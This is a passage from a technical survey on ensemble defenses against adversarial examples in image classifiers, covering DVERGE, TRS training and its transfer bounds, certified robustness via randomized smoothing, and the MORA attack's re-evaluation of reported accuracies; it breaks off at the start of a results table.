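Adversarial training pushes a network to give up any feature an attacker can exploit. A DVERGE member trains on examples made for other members, so it can keep a non-robust feature that the others do not use. Yang and colleagues considered this difference fundamental and expected it to preserve accuracy, because non-robust features help with ordinary images. In their experiments, DVERGE ensembles classified 91–92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 77–79% for adversarially trained ensembles. DVERGE's members also keep changing in response to one another, whereas the source networks in ensemble adversarial training are fixed.

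*TRS* instead describes the method as "essentially performing adversarial training for different base models". It says this may be why DVERGE does well against single-step attacks, which follow the gradient at the original image. At epsilon 0.02, a DVERGE ensemble kept 63.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM but only 10.5% under 50 steps of PGD.

Tests of individual members give some support to both descriptions. Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked three released DVERGE members individually with PGD and broke all of them completely. This would not happen to adversarially trained networks at the usual epsilon. But when Yang and colleagues distilled features only from early layers, the members gained some white-box robustness at epsilon 0.01, which they found surprising and did not explain. DVERGE may therefore provide a small part of the robustness that adversarial training does, enough to matter only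 against small perturbations.

### Transfer between members

To measure transfer, Yang and colleagues picked 1,000 test images that every member classified correctly. They attacked each member with 50 steps of PGD from five random starts, at epsilon 0.03, and counted how often the result fooled another member. With three ResNet-20s, the rates were:

| Training method | Successful attacks on one member that also fool another |
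|---|---|
| ADP | 60–70% |
| GAL | over 80% between two of the three members |
| DVERGE | 3–6% |

Pang and colleagues had found less transfer with ADP than with ordinary training, but most attacks could still transfer. *TRS* also measured low transfer for DVERGE, at epsilon 0.04, so that result does not depend on one group's tests.

In larger ensembles, transfer rates were less uniform across pairs of members. The epsilon used for distillation mattered, and Yang and colleagues chose 0.07 for three members and 0.05 for five or eight. When they trained five members at 0.07, transfer fell between most pairs, but 79% of the second member's adversarial examples fooled the fourth, and 48% of the fourth's fooled the second. An ensemble can therefore have a low average transfer rate even though two of its members still share most of their weaknesses. Yang and colleagues left the cause to future work.

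### Attacks from outside surrogates

To measure transfer from models outside the ensemble, Yang and colleagues used the test described for GAL, in which the target must classify all 30 adversarial versions of an image correctly. The surrogates were ensembles of three, five and eight ordinary ResNet-20s. Yang and colleagues attacked each surrogate with PGD with momentum from three random starts, and with two attacks designed to transfer well. One randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, and the other gives more weight to gradients that pass through the shortcuts between a ResNet's layers. Counting each random start as a separate attack, they ran five attacks on each surrogate with two different losses for 100 steps each, which produced the $3\times5\times2=30$ versions.

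They then repeated the test with surrogates trained by the same method as the target. DVERGE ensembles had the following accuracies, in percent:

| Members | Ordinary surrogates, epsilon 0.01 | Ordinary surrogates, epsilon 0.03 | DVERGE surrogates, epsilon 0.01 | DVERGE surrogates, epsilon 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.2 | 51.0 | 75.4 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 83.8 | 55.0 | 77.2 | 26.7 |
| 8 | 85.2 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 32.0 |

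At epsilon 0.03, surrogates trained with DVERGE cut the accuracy of DVERGE ensembles by about half. DVERGE still did better than GAL, whose best accuracy against GAL surrogates was 13.8%. A surrogate trained like the target is not always the best choice for an attacker. Three-member ADP ensembles kept 34.7% accuracy against ADP surrogates at epsilon 0.01 but only 20.9% against ordinary ones, though an attacker can try both. The tests did not include surrogates trained on the target's outputs, the kind that worked best against ADP.

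Adversarial training was a stronger defense than DVERGE against all but the smallest perturbations. Against attacks from ordinary surrogates at epsilon 0.01, an ensemble of three adversarially trained members kept 76.3% accuracy, about seven points less than DVERGE. By 0.02 it was ahead, and at 0.03 it kept 73.2% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for DVERGE.

Across the settings tested, the transfer rate within an ensemble was a poor guide to its accuracy under attacks from outside. Three members trained with a distillation epsilon of 0.03 had a transfer rate of only 8–10%, but the ensemble's accuracy was 4.2% under attacks from the ordinary surrogates at epsilon 0.03. Raising the distillation epsilon to 0.07 lowered the transfer rate only slightly, to 3–6%, but raised accuracy to 53.2%. The five-member ensemble had 66.5% accuracy even though one pair shared most of its weaknesses, compared with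 57.2% for the ensemble trained with a distillation epsilon of 0.05.

The choice of layer had a similar effect. Distilling only from late layers reduced transfer between members more than distilling only from early ones, but made the ensemble less robust. Ensembles trained with the last block of layers kept 32.8% accuracy against the ordinary surrogates at epsilon 0.03, compared with 50.7% for the first block and 51.0% when the layer was chosen at random. Yang and colleagues attribute the first block's advantage over the last to the extra robustness that early layers gave each member.

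### White-box attacks on the combined output

For the white-box test, Yang and colleagues averaged the members' probabilities and attacked the result with 50 steps of PGD from five random starts. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows, in percent:

| Ensemble | Epsilon 0.01 | Epsilon 0.02 | Epsilon 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 members | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADP, 3 members | 9.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GAL, 3 members | 9.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
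| DVERGE, 3 members | 37.4 | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| GAL, 8 members | 38.8 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 56.5 | 26.3 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training, 3 members | 69.1 | 59.2 | 48.2 |

DVERGE did better than ADP and GAL at every epsilon in the table, but much worse than adversarial training. At epsilon 0.03, an attack on one of its three members fooled another 3–6% of the time, but an attack on their average left 2.2% of images correctly classified. One perturbation can exploit several members' weaknesses at once, as with the DVERGE mixture that picked a member at random.

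Adding members made DVERGE ensembles more robust, which it did not do for GAL under transfer attack. With the distillation epsilon fixed at 0.05, white-box accuracy at epsilon 0.01 rose from 32.3% with three members to 48.9% with five and 57.9% with eight. Accuracy against ordinary surrogates at epsilon 0.03 rose from 26.6% to 57.2% and then to 63.6%. A reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS (2020) asked whether the benefit would level off as the ensemble grew. The smaller gain from five members to eight suggests that it might. The reviewer also asked whether larger images would give an attacker enough room to fool every member at once. The paper's experiments can't settle this because they all use CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide.

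Yang and colleagues checked for some of the problems that had undermined the original ADP results. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 50 lowered DVERGE's accuracy at epsilon 0.01 by no more than 1.2 points, so the attack had converged. White-box attacks also lowered DVERGE's accuracy more than transfer attacks did, as they should. The eight-member ADP ensemble failed this check, keeping 4.9% accuracy under white-box attack at epsilon 0.02 but only 0.4% under transfer attack. *TRS* independently measured 37.1% accuracy for DVERGE under PGD at epsilon 0.01, close to the original 37.4%.

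These checks show that the attack was run properly, but a different attack may still be stronger. In the same test, ADP kept 9.3% accuracy at epsilon 0.01, but an earlier attack along the decision boundary had reduced another ADP ensemble to zero accuracy at that epsilon. *MORA* (2022), the re-evaluation discussed below, found that standard attacks had also overestimated DVERGE's white-box robustness.

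Yang and colleagues expected DVERGE to have low accuracy under white-box attacks and under transfer attacks with a large epsilon, because they aimed "to diversify the adversarial vulnerability rather than completely eliminate it". They write that "DVERGE is reliant on adversarial training to defend against white-box attacks", and they tested the two together. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) still use such a combination as a baseline in *Learning from Peers*. Without adversarial training, the defense depends on keeping the members' parameters secret, which Yang and colleagues warn may be difficult because earlier studies had recovered details of a model by querying it.

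## Adding smoothness to misaligned gradients: TRS and what can be proved

GAL penalizes alignment between members' gradients at the training images, but the gradients can change direction sharply a short distance away. Transferability Reduced Smooth (TRS) training adds a penalty meant to prevent this. *TRS* (2021), by Zhuolin Yang, Linyi Li and colleagues, introduced the method along with theorems on how often attacks transfer between two members. Those theorems do not cover an ensemble's averaged output, but other work proves guarantees for it.

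### Orthogonal gradients with nearly identical boundaries

*TRS* argues that two models can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere and still have almost the same decision boundary. A small example shows how. Take an image with two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and let $z(a)$ be a fine zigzag with slopes of +1 and −1 that always stays between −0.001 and 0.001. Give two members the margins

$$m_1=b-z(a),\qquad m_2=b+z(a),$$

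so that each is correct while its margin is positive. Their gradients are $(-z',1)$ and $(z',1)$, where $z'$ is the slope of the zigzag. The product of the two is $1-z'^2=0$, so they are at right angles everywhere except at the corners. Yet the two boundaries are never more than 0.002 apart, and lowering $b$ from 1 to −0.01 fools both members.

This works only because each gradient changes direction abruptly at every corner. A smoothness condition rules that out. Member $i$ is $\beta$-smooth if, for any two images $x$ and $x'$ and any label $y$,

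$$\|\nabla_x L_i(x,y)-\nabla_x L_i(x',y)\|_2\le\beta\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

A small $\beta$ means the gradient changes slowly, so its direction at one image remains informative at nearby images. At $\beta=0$ the loss is linear.

### Two bounds on transfer

Suppose someone attacks member 1 by adding a perturbation $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$ to an image $x$. The attack transfers to member 2, written $T=1$, if both members classify $x$ correctly and both misclassify $x+\delta$. *TRS* gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that $T=1$, both for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label and for attacks that accept any wrong label. The bounds for the second kind are as follows.

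The lower bound is

$$\Pr(T=1)\ge(1-\alpha)-(\eta_1+\eta_2)-\frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)-c_1(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_2}-\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_2}\sqrt{2-2\underline S}.$$

- $\alpha$ is the largest share of images on which the attack fails against member 1.
- $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the members' error rates on unaltered images.
- $\underline S$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the two members' loss gradients over all images and labels.
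- $c_1$ and $c_2$ are estimates of how far an attack must move an image. For each image, take the rise in the true label's loss that would make the member wrong, and divide it by the length of the gradient. Then $c_1$ is the smallest such distance for member 1 and $c_2$ the largest for member 2, after subtracting $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ from the rise for $c_1$ and adding it for $c_2$.

The proof first uses a Taylor expansion to approximate each loss near $x$ with a linear function, with an error of at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. Next, two gradients scaled to length 1 with cosine similarity $s$ are $\sqrt{2-2s}$ apart. When $s$ is close to 1, a perturbation that moves along one gradient therefore moves nearly as far along the other. Finally, Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns this into a probability bound.

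The lower bound in *TRS* is correct but almost never informative. *TRS* describes it as a positive constant minus a term that shrinks as the gradients align, but rearranging the formula shows that the constant is positive only if $c_1$ exceeds $c_2$. This means member 2 must be easier to fool on its hardest image than member 1 is on its easiest. Two identical networks can never meet this condition, even though every successful attack transfers between them.

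The upper bound matters more for a defense:

$$\Pr(T=1)\le\frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\overline S}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the members' average losses on unaltered images, $B$ is the greatest length of any loss gradient, and $\overline S$ is the highest cosine similarity over all images and labels. $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either member has for any wrong label on any image. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

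This proof also starts with a Taylor expansion. The angle between the perturbation and at least one of the two gradients is at least half the angle between the gradients. For the member with that gradient, the true label's loss rises by at most about $\epsilon B\sqrt{(1+\overline S)/2}$, while a wrong label's loss falls by at most about $\epsilon B$. The attack can therefore fool that member only if the member's loss on the unaltered image was already high, and Markov's inequality limits how often that happens.

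By this formula, shortening the gradients protects an ensemble much more than misaligning them does. The bracket equals 2 when the gradients are parallel and 1.71 when they are at right angles, a reduction of 15%, whereas halving the length of the gradients halves the whole term.

### Whether the bounds cover a joint attack

Both theorems concern an attack on one member that also fools another. A white-box attacker would instead optimize one perturbation against both members. The upper bound still holds in that case, because the argument about angles in its proof applies to every perturbation $\delta$.

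The theorem bounds only how often both members of a pair are wrong, but an ensemble that averages its members' outputs can fail when just one is wrong. The theorem is more useful for a majority vote among three members, which fails only if at least two of them fail. On images that all three classify correctly before the attack, the sum of the three pairwise bounds therefore limits how often any attack can defeat the vote.

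This sum is unlikely to be small for real networks. $\overline S$ reaches 1 if two members' gradients align on even one image, and $\ell_{\min}$ is small if a wrong label seems plausible for even one image. ReLU networks have no finite $\beta$, because their gradients jump. *TRS* gives no numerical values of the bounds for its trained ensembles.

The theorems also measure perturbations by Euclidean length, while the main experiments limit the change to each pixel. The argument about angles gives the same factor of $\sqrt2$ as the earlier two-pixel example, where gradients at right angles gave no protection under a per-pixel limit.

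### The training loss

For two members with loss gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the TRS penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TRS}}=\lambda_a\left|\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}\right|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\rho}\Big(\|\nabla_x L_1(\hat x,y)\|_2+\|\nabla_x L_2(\hat x,y)\|_2\Big).$$

TRS training adds a penalty, averaged over all pairs of members, to the members' average classification loss. The penalty's first term is the absolute value of the cosine that Kariyappa and Qureshi penalize. Its second term penalizes long gradients at the point within $\rho$ of the training image where they are longest.

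The second term is a proxy for smoothness, which is hard to penalize directly. It limits $B$, the length of the gradients, and is meant to lower $\beta$ indirectly by keeping the network's weights small. Training searches for the worst point with six steps of PGD, each of size $\rho/3$, that maximize gradient length instead of loss. The radius $\rho$ grows steadily during training.

This search makes training slow. On one graphics processor, a pass through CIFAR-10 took 1,292 seconds with TRS, 350 with DVERGE and 33 with ADP. The 200 passes used for TRS therefore take about 72 hours. Cutting the search to one step lowered accuracy on MNIST under PGD at epsilon 0.15 from 85.1% to 70.1%, still far above DVERGE's 28.8%. With twenty steps, accuracy was 85.5%.

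### Results against white-box and transfer attacks

The experiments used three ResNet-20s. Under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, *TRS* reports these accuracies, in percent:

| Attack | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, epsilon 0.02 | 58.8 | 19.2 | 63.8 | 44.2 |
| PGD, epsilon 0.01 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 37.1 | 50.5 |
| PGD, epsilon 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| MIM, epsilon 0.02 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 14.4 | 17.2 |
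| C&W, stronger setting | 25.9 | 28.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

TRS did best under every attack here except FGSM, the weakest. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 50 lowered TRS's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so that attack had converged. On CIFAR-100, TRS had 23.0% accuracy under PGD at 0.01, about twice that of DVERGE. On CIFAR-10, TRS was still much less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained ensemble in the DVERGE experiments, though that ensemble was less accurate on unaltered images. The next section covers a stronger attack on TRS.

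The main transfer test used ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight networks as surrogates and counted an image as broken if any of 18 attempts succeeded:

| | Ordinary ensemble | GAL | DVERGE | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.1 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 86.7 |
| Epsilon 0.01 | 10.0 | 74.6 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Epsilon 0.03 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 49.8 | 65.8 |
| Epsilon 0.05 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 14.4 | 45.5 |
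| Epsilon 0.07 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 26.7 |

TRS has a large advantage at the higher epsilons but is about five points less accurate than DVERGE on unaltered images. The test did not include surrogates trained with TRS. Surrogates trained like the target had cut DVERGE's accuracy at epsilon 0.03 by about half, so the TRS column probably overstates how well TRS would resist an attacker who knows the training method.

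### Which of the two terms does the work

The researchers also trained ensembles with only one of the two terms:

| Attack | Similarity term only | Smoothness term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD, epsilon 0.15 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, epsilon 0.04 | 35.0 | 9.3 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, epsilon 0.02 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-10, MIM, epsilon 0.02 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
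| CIFAR-10, C&W | 17.6 | 43.0 | 58.1 |

Under PGD and MIM, almost all of the robustness comes from the smoothness term, which does not require the members to differ. If a member's gradients are small throughout a region, its loss cannot rise quickly anywhere in that region, so the member is more robust on its own. Making the gradients diverge as well adds only 1.3 points under PGD on CIFAR-10, but 15 points under C&W.

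With the similarity term alone, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM at epsilon 0.02 but zero under PGD at only 0.01. Single-step attacks evidently missed adversarial examples that were easy to find in several steps. *TRS* presents the failure under PGD as confirmation of its theory.

TRS also gains robustness by searching near each training image for gradients to shorten. A variant that penalized gradient length only at the image itself kept 15.7% accuracy under PGD at 0.01, compared with 50.5% for TRS.

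### Certifying the combined output

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given limit can change the prediction for a particular image. It therefore gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified.

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, extended robustness certificates from single networks to ensembles. An average of several networks is one large network with an extra linear layer at the end, so existing methods can certify it directly. They used two such methods. Mixed-integer programming was too slow for all but very shallow networks. The other method computes an outer bound on the outputs that permitted perturbations can produce, and certifies an image if the true class scores highest everywhere within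 that bound. The bound also includes outputs that no permitted perturbation can produce, so the method fails to certify some robust images.

Jonas and Evans also consider a unanimity rule, under which the ensemble rejects an image unless every member gives the same answer. An attacker then has to make every member give the same wrong answer. They prove that a certificate for the average also covers this rule. If the true class has a higher average score than a wrong class, at least one member must also score the true class higher, so the members cannot all choose that wrong class.

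For diversity, they trained each member to be robust on different digits. One member of a pair might resist attacks on images of even digits and the other on odd ones. On MNIST at epsilon 0.1, with averaged outputs, the results were:

| Ensemble | Certified accuracy | Error on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| One network, robust on all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% |
| Two networks, digits grouped by similarity | 78.1% | 3.0% |
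| Five networks, two digits each | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten networks, one digit each | 85.6% | 1.5% |

The gain of almost 13 points is a guarantee against joint attacks, which a measured transfer rate cannot provide. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from diversity, because the ten-member ensemble has ten times as many parameters as the single network, and Jonas and Evans did not compare it with one larger network or with several networks that were each robust on all digits. Under the unanimity rule, the ten networks made errors on 0.1% of unaltered images but rejected 9.7% of them.

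Certifying the members separately was nearly useless for a majority vote among five, because it requires three members to be robust on the same image and the training made only one member robust on any given digit. Jonas and Evans note that their methods do not yet scale beyond tiny models.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks. It adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation shorter than

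$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the certified radius is about 0.64 in Euclidean length. Since $p$ has to be estimated from samples, the guarantee is statistical, typically with 99.9% confidence.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, applied this to ensembles. The two lead researchers are the same as for TRS, but this time their main theorem concerns the combined output. Let $m_j(x)$ be the gap between member $j$'s probabilities for the true class and for some wrong class. If the probabilities are $\beta$-smooth, then the average of $N$ members withstands every perturbation up to length $r$ if, for every wrong class,

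$$\Big\|\frac1N\sum_j\nabla_x m_j(x)\Big\|_2\le\frac1r\cdot\frac1N\sum_j m_j(x)-\beta r .$$

Changing $-\beta r$ to $+\beta r$ gives a condition that every robust ensemble must meet. The left side is the length of the average gradient that a joint attacker follows. This length is small if the members' gradients partly cancel or if each gradient is small.

A corollary compares the ensemble with its members. In the ideal case of two linear members with equal margins, each robust up to length $r$ and with gradients at cosine $c$, the average is robust up to

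$$R=r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}} .$$

Gradients at right angles therefore increase the radius by a factor of 1.41, but ordinary networks, whose gradients Adam and colleagues found to be weakly aligned, would already increase it by a factor of 1.29.

This theorem motivates the training method, but the certificates come from applying randomized smoothing to the whole ensemble. Ordinary networks have such a large $\beta$ that the theorem would certify almost nothing. Averaging the probabilities over noise reduces $\beta$ to at most $2/\sigma^2$, but the condition then cannot hold for any radius above $0.71\sigma$, since a margin is never greater than 1. Yang and colleagues used values of $\sigma$ up to 1 and reported results for radii of 2 and more.

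Their method, diversity-regularized training (DRT), adds two terms for each pair of members that both classify a noisy image correctly. The first is the length of the sum of their margin gradients, and the second rewards larger margins. The first term is lowest when the gradients cancel, the same arrangement that *TRS* criticizes in GAL as contradictory. The second term discourages the other easy solution, in which all gradients vanish.

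The ensembles averaged three ResNet-110s trained with SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training for smoothed networks. The certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, were as follows.

| Euclidean radius | Best single network | Ensemble without DRT | Ensemble with DRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| 1.0 | 35.0 | 36.2 | 39.5 |
| 1.5 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 30.3 |
| 2.0 | 17.5 | 16.0 | 20.3 |

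DRT gained between 2.8 and 6.9 points over the best single network. Yang and colleagues highlight an improvement from 16.0% to 20.3% at radius 2.0, but one single network in their comparison had 17.5%. On ImageNet, DRT gained about three points at radii of 2 and 3 but did much worse at small radii. At radius 0.5, the best single network had 57.0% certified accuracy and the best DRT ensemble had 46.8%.

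These guarantees compare well with the measured results for TRS. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a Euclidean radius of 1.25 covers every perturbation that changes each value by at most 0.0225. At that radius, DRT guarantees 36.0% accuracy, while TRS kept at most 15.1% under white-box attack at the smaller epsilon of 0.02. A single SmoothAdv network already guarantees 28.5%, so most of this difference does not come from diversity. The smoothed networks are also much larger, and each prediction takes many evaluations.

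Ensembling can improve certificates without any diversity penalty. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) averaged the logits of networks that differed only in their random training seed. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had average certified radii 5% to 21% larger than their strongest member's. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results also show a gain of six points at radius 0.5 for networks trained only with noise, although they call the benefit of ordinary ensembles marginal.

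The explanation is that noise shifts each network's scores somewhat differently, and averaging cancels part of the shift. If $\zeta$ is the correlation between two members' responses to the noise, an average of $k$ members has

$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

times the variance of one member. With $\zeta=0.3$, five members reduce the variance to 44% and ten to 37%, and no number of members can bring it below 30%. Lower variance makes the most common answer more common, which increases $p$ and with it the certified radius. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) extends this analysis to members trained by different methods.

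The argument from independence holds here because the noise is random and no attacker chooses it. When members err on different noisy copies, the others can outvote them. By the smoothing theorem, that agreement guarantees robustness to every perturbation within the radius, including one optimized against all the members together.

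## Attacking the ensemble's decision instead of its average loss: the MORA re-evaluation

Unlike a certificate, the white-box accuracies reported for ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS cover only the attacks their testers ran, mostly PGD and its close relatives. In *MORA*, Yunrui Yu, Xitong Gao and Cheng-Zhong Xu tested all four defenses with the same set of attacks, including a new one built for ensembles. This model-reweighing attack (MORA) adjusts how much each member contributes to the gradient at every step. At an epsilon of 0.01, it brought ADP ensembles close to zero accuracy and cut the accuracy of the larger GAL ensembles by more than half, but an eight-member DVERGE ensemble lost only four points.

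### When a minority decides

An attack on a majority vote among eight members has to turn at least four of them. An ensemble that averages can fail with fewer. Suppose there are two classes, and a perturbation leaves five members giving the true class a probability of 0.6 and three giving it 0.01. The average is

$$\frac{5\times0.6+3\times0.01}{8}\approx0.38,$$

so the ensemble is wrong although most of its members are right.

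The perturbation has also affected the five correct members. Even if the other three gave the true class no probability, the ensemble would err only if these five gave it less than 0.8 on average. An attacker therefore needs to fool a few members completely and lower the others' confidence in the true class.

When an ensemble averages logits, fooling one member may be enough to change its decision. If there are two classes and seven members each give the true class a probability of 0.6, the gaps between their two logits add up to 2.84. An eighth member that gives the true class a probability below 0.055 outweighs the other seven combined.

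Yu, Gao and Xu counted how many members still classified the input correctly after successful attacks on trained eight-member ensembles. Fooling three members was often enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and fooling two when it averaged logits. In a transfer test, such a perturbation would count as harmless to most members.

Conversely, an attack can fool most of the members and still fail. If five members give the true class 0.45 and three give it 0.99, the average is 0.65.

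### Why ordinary attacks stall

Yu, Gao and Xu give two reasons why standard attacks overestimate the robustness of ensembles. One is the softmax inside each member. Let $m_i$ be member $i$'s margin, the gap between its logit for the true class and its highest other logit. With two classes, the gradient of the averaged probability $\bar p_y$ is

$$\nabla_x\,\bar p_y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla_x m_i ,$$

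where $p_i$ is the probability that member $i$ gives to the true class. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an undecided member and about 0.0001 for one that is 99.99% sure. A confident member has almost no influence on the direction of the attack, even when the attack has to weaken that member to succeed. If all the members are confident, the whole gradient is tiny.

*Strength in Numbers* (2018), which tested adversarially trained ensembles, had already warned that applying a softmax before averaging could mask gradients. As a check, it also ran PGD on the members' raw logit gaps and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. The main tests of ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS all averaged probabilities.

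The other reason is that diverse gradients partly cancel when averaged. If eight gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another, their average is only 0.35 times as long as each of them, and it is even shorter if they partly oppose one another.

Section 3.2 of *MORA*, which explains this cancellation, mistakenly attributes GAL's penalty on the cosine similarity between the members' loss gradients to ADP, which has no gradient term. The paper's overview of earlier defenses describes the two methods more accurately. The mistake affects how to read the results, because cancellation should hinder attacks on GAL more than attacks on ADP.

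### Weighting members by their effect on the decision

Let $m_E$ be the margin of the combined output, which falls below zero when the ensemble errs. The weight of member $i$ is the rate at which the ensemble's margin changes with the member's own:

$$w_i=\frac{\partial m_E}{\partial m_i}.$$

Take averaged probabilities first. Suppose member $i$ gives probability $s_y$ to the true class and $s_r$ to its strongest rival. Raising the rival's logit by a small amount $t$ narrows the member's margin by $t$. By the standard derivative of softmax, $s_r$ then rises by $s_r(1-s_r)\,t$ and $s_y$ falls by $s_y s_r\,t$. The difference between them shrinks by the sum of the two changes, and averaging over $N$ members divides this by $N$:

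$$w_i=\frac1N\,s_r\,(1+s_y-s_r).$$

Lowering the true class's logit instead would give $\frac1N s_y(1-s_y+s_r)$. The two formulas agree only when there are two classes. The derivation also assumes that the member and the ensemble have the same strongest rival class. This assumption is least likely to hold for ADP, which trains members to rank different wrong labels second.

A majority vote has no usable derivative, so MORA replaces each member's vote with a very sharp softmax of the logits divided by $\tau=0.1$. Each member's weight has the same form as before, except that $s_y$ and $s_r$ come from this sharper softmax and there is an extra factor of $1/\tau$. When the ensemble averages logits instead, every member has the same weight.

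Under all three rules, Yu, Gao and Xu set the weight to zero for any member that is already wrong, which frees the attack to work on the others. For two classes, and leaving out the constant $1/N$, the weights are:

| Member's probability for the true class | Averaged probabilities | Softened vote | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.000000006 | 1 |
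| 0.999 | 0.002 | practically 0 | 1 |

The weights favor members whose predictions are close to changing. This preference is extreme when the ensemble decides by vote, because lowering a member's confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 does not change its vote.

With two classes, the factor $s_r(1+s_y-s_r)$ in the formula for averaged probabilities equals $2p_i(1-p_i)$, twice the factor already in the ordinary gradient. The weighting therefore changes the attack's direction only by dropping members that are already wrong. With ten classes, the directions can differ in other ways too.

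ARC also tracks which members are wrong, but it considers members one at a time, whereas MORA combines all the remaining members into a single loss.

### The loss and the algorithm

MORA computes a weighted sum of the members' logits and mixes it with the ensemble's ordinary output $z_E$:

$$L_{\mathrm{MORA}}=L\Big(\lambda\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{norm}(z_E),\;y\Big).$$

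Here $L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the attack sees only the combined output, and at 1 it sees only the weighted members. The function norm divides a set of scores by its own margin:

$$\mathrm{norm}(z)=\mathbf 1[m(z)>0]\;\frac{z}{m(z)} .$$

The attack treats the weights and this divisor as constants when it computes gradients. After the division, the true class's score is exactly 1 above the next highest, however confident the networks are. If a set of scores already ranks a wrong class highest, norm sets those scores to zero and the attack relies on the other term.

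The division matters because cross-entropy has a very small gradient when a model is confident. With two classes and a margin of 20, the loss multiplies the gradient of the margin by about $2\times10^{-9}$. Dividing the scores by 20 first raises this factor to about 0.013. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so the division would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but it protects the attack from rounding errors.

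Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, studied this rounding error for single networks. Earlier attacks had worked well by dividing the logits by their margin, which sets the margin to 1. Yu, Xu and colleagues derived the best margin to aim for at each step, which is about 1.28 for a two-class model that still classifies the input correctly. The choice between these two values made little difference, but leaving the logits unscaled could make a network look much more robust than it was. One CIFAR-10 network had 79.1% accuracy under PGD with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.1% once the attack rescaled the logits. For the other networks in the comparison, the gap was less than four points.

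The full MORA attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within epsilon of the original image.
2. Compute every member's logits, merge them by the ensemble's own rule, and stop if the combined output is already wrong.
3. Compute the weights and take the sign of the gradient of the MORA loss.
4. Use this sign to move a running estimate of the adversarial image, then bring the estimate back within epsilon. The step size is $\epsilon(1+\cos(\pi t/T))$ at step $t$ of $T$.
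5. Move the image three quarters of the way to the new estimate and add a quarter of its previous move, so that it keeps some momentum.
6. Repeat from step 2, and give up after $T$ steps.

The first step has size $2\epsilon$, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and the last steps are close to zero.

The basic version of MORA runs 100 steps for each of five values of $\lambda$, from 0 to 1. The strongest version adds 100 steps targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, for a total of at most 1,400 steps per image, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack.

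To see what the weighting contributed, Yu, Gao and Xu also ran MORA without it. This version made faster progress at first but improved little after about ten steps. With the weighting, MORA needed 7 steps to surpass the 500-step results of PGD, C&W and the two PGD variants in AutoAttack against a three-member DVERGE ensemble. It needed 10 steps against eight DVERGE members and 31 against eight GAL members.

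### What happened to the reported accuracies

All the ensembles consisted of ResNet-20s. Yu, Gao and Xu used already available networks for ADP, GAL and DVERGE, but trained the TRS ensembles themselves with the official code because nobody had released trained ones. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.01, with averaged probabilities. "Nominal" is the figure the paper treats as the defense's reported accuracy. PGD had five random starts of 100 steps each.

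| Ensemble | Unaltered images | Nominal | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
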